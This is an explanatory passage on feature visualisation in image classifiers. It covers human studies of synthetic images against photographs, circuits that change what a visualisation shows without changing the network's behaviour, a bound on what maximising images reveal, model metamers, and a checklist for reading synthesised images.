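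Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when guided by synthetic images and 92% of the time when guided by ImageNet photographs. They also answered several seconds faster with the photographs. Without a guide, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

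Photographs may have an advantage here because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that photographs are the right test because people want explanations of how networks respond to natural images. But supporters of synthetic images claim that an optimised image might isolate the part that matters, such as a dog's eye rather than its whole face. This experiment didn't measure that advantage.

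Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The study recruited 323 people online, and 50 per condition passed its checks.

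People got about 67% right with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with the alternatives. These included photographs, a mixture of both kinds, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without any guide, people got 60%, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even on the task that should have suited synthetic images best.

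Both studies used only GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of test on nine networks with over 1,900 participants. People guided by photographs scored about 80%, whichever network they were predicting. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network on which the researchers tried them. They left out the vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method of synthesising images for them. Synthetic images were more helpful for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, as one might expect from its recognisable gradients, but photographs were still far better.

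The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, rather than the most extreme ones, as the strongly activating choice. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. Even a clear picture of what activates a unit most may therefore be little help in predicting its response to photographs that activate it a bit less.

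These experiments tested individual units and channels, mostly inside the network. People may find it easier to predict how a class logit responds, since they already know what a gorilla looks like, but then a correct prediction wouldn't show that the synthetic image had taught them anything.

### A circuit that changes the picture

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives three arguments against relying on these images. The first is that someone can change what a visualisation shows while hardly affecting how the network behaves on photographs.

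They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet. One unit, E, distinguishes photographs from the images that occur during optimisation. Suppose E is 1 for a photograph and 0 otherwise. F is the original unit, D is a decoy that responds to any pattern the designer likes, and k is a large constant. The circuit can then compute

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

With k = 100, D = 8 and F = 5, the first term is zero for a photograph and the second is 5, so A behaves like the original unit. During optimisation, the first term is 8 and the second is zero, so the search moves towards the decoy's pattern. In one demonstration, the resulting picture was the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

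A second method, which needs no detector, adds a term that stays at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. Optimised images usually push the activation well past that level, so the added term dominates the optimisation. The researchers made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

This matters most to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. The result proves that two networks can treat photographs almost identically and still yield completely different visualisations, so a visualisation alone can't establish how a network treats photographs. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such circuits.

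### Different paths through the network

The second argument concerns unmodified networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared GoogLeNet's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for a synthetic image of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

Through the first two thirds of the network's layers, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was roughly zero. A synthetic crocodile was no more like photographs of crocodiles than photographs of flowers or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers conclude that the network processes the two kinds of image along largely different paths, which casts doubt on using synthetic images to explain how it processes photographs.

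The measurement is convincing, but its meaning is less clear. Early layers respond to colours and textures, which are strange in synthetic images. A pencil drawing of a crocodile might also differ from photographs in those layers, even though it clearly shows a crocodile. A comparison with drawings would help to tell whether the low similarity means that the classifier reaches its answer in a different way or only that the synthetic images have an unusual style.

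Geirhos and colleagues also found units in ordinary networks that never activate on any ImageNet training photograph. These "silent" units make up 2.3% to 4.4% of the units in three ResNets, but GoogLeNet has almost none. When they visualised whole silent channels, the pictures looked just like those of active channels. A detailed picture of a channel is therefore not evidence that the network uses it. This objection doesn't apply to a class logit, which the classifier always uses.

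### What a maximum leaves open

The third argument is mathematical. Suppose we know only which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The safest prediction for any other image is then the midpoint of the two activations, which is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general.

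Even linear functions have this problem. The four-pixel classifier with weights (1, −2, 3, −1) has its highest logit, 4, at (1, 0, 1, 0) and its lowest, −3, at (0, 1, 0, 1). A classifier with weights (3, −1, 1, −2) has the same maximum and minimum at the same two images. But the image (1, 1, 0, 0) gets a logit of −1 from the first classifier, which is closer to the minimum, and 2 from the second, which is closer to the maximum. We can't tell from the two visualisations which classifier we have.

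The theorem rules out a guarantee, but visualisations can still succeed in practice. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study were right 82% of the time, so the functions that networks learn from photographs must be easier to predict than the worst case. People also know things that the theorem leaves out, such as what kinds of object were in the training set. The theorem is strongest against the claim that a visualisation can explain a network we know nothing else about.

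### How defenders reply

Some replies accept the criticism and narrow the claim. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that visualisation isn't a "dead end", and in a later conference poster they recommend it for exploring a network and forming hypotheses rather than confirming them.

An essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems draws a similar conclusion from how researchers choose regularisers. They adjust the settings until the pictures look intelligible, much as a careless experimenter might adjust an analysis until the result is significant, so intelligible pictures are weak evidence that the network has learned intelligible features. The essay still defends the method as a first step, because the method can show the most intelligible part of what a unit does. It also cautions that the fine patterns a regulariser removes may still play a part in classifying photographs.

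Fel and colleagues put more of the blame on the regularisers. If they are right, a better-constrained method such as MACO may not share the older method's failures. Borowski and colleagues also leave open whether other methods would do better in their test. VITAL, which matches the features of real photographs, partly answers the objection about different paths. But because VITAL is designed to produce this match, the match is no longer independent evidence that the picture is a good explanation.

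Better regularisers could well make the images more useful to people, but the mathematical argument would still hold, because even a more natural-looking maximum is only one point on the function.

### Model metamers

One can also look for images that a network can't distinguish from a given photograph. Feather and colleagues (2023) call these model metamers. If h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer and x₀ is the photograph, the search minimises

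‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖².

In the four-pixel classifier, (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) both have a logit of −0.5, so they are metamers for its output. Matching the thousands of activations in a layer of a deep network is a much stricter condition than raising one logit, yet people often can't recognise images synthesised to meet it.

This avoids part of the objection about different paths. If two images produce exactly the same activations at one layer, their activations also match at every later layer, so the classifier gives both the same label with the same confidence. Their activations at earlier layers can still differ. A metamer therefore shows what the network has discarded by the chosen layer, including differences that matter a great deal to people, but not which parts of the photograph led to the label.

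### A checklist for reading a synthesised image

1. State the regulariser and its settings, the starting image, the number of runs and how you chose the pictures to show. If you adjusted the settings by eye, keep them fixed and try them on classes you haven't looked at yet.

2. Vary the regulariser. A feature that appears with a blur, with fixed magnitudes and with random movements is less likely to come from any one of them. All three suppress fine detail, however, so include a run without regularisation before concluding that the classifier ignores it. With a learned generator, also check whether the generator adds the feature by itself.

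3. Compare the picture with natural examples. Look at the photographs with the highest scores, then at some with merely high or middling scores, since the 2023 experiments found that people's understanding broke down there. If the photographs suggest a simpler explanation, the synthetic image needs further support.

4. Test the image on a second model, preferably one with a different design. Agreement between models doesn't replace human judgement, though. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. When people chose between the networks' label and three others that suited the image's visible features, they picked the networks' label less often than chance.

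5. Confirm the explanation by intervening on real photographs. To test whether the classifier relies on the grass under a lawn mower, for example, replace the grass with paving in photographs of mowers and measure the logit, then change an equally large area of background as a control. If the logit falls from 12 to 5 without the grass but only to 11.5 in the control, the classifier does use the grass. Try more than one replacement, because paving could lower the score for reasons of its own, and add grass to photographs without mowers to see whether the score rises.
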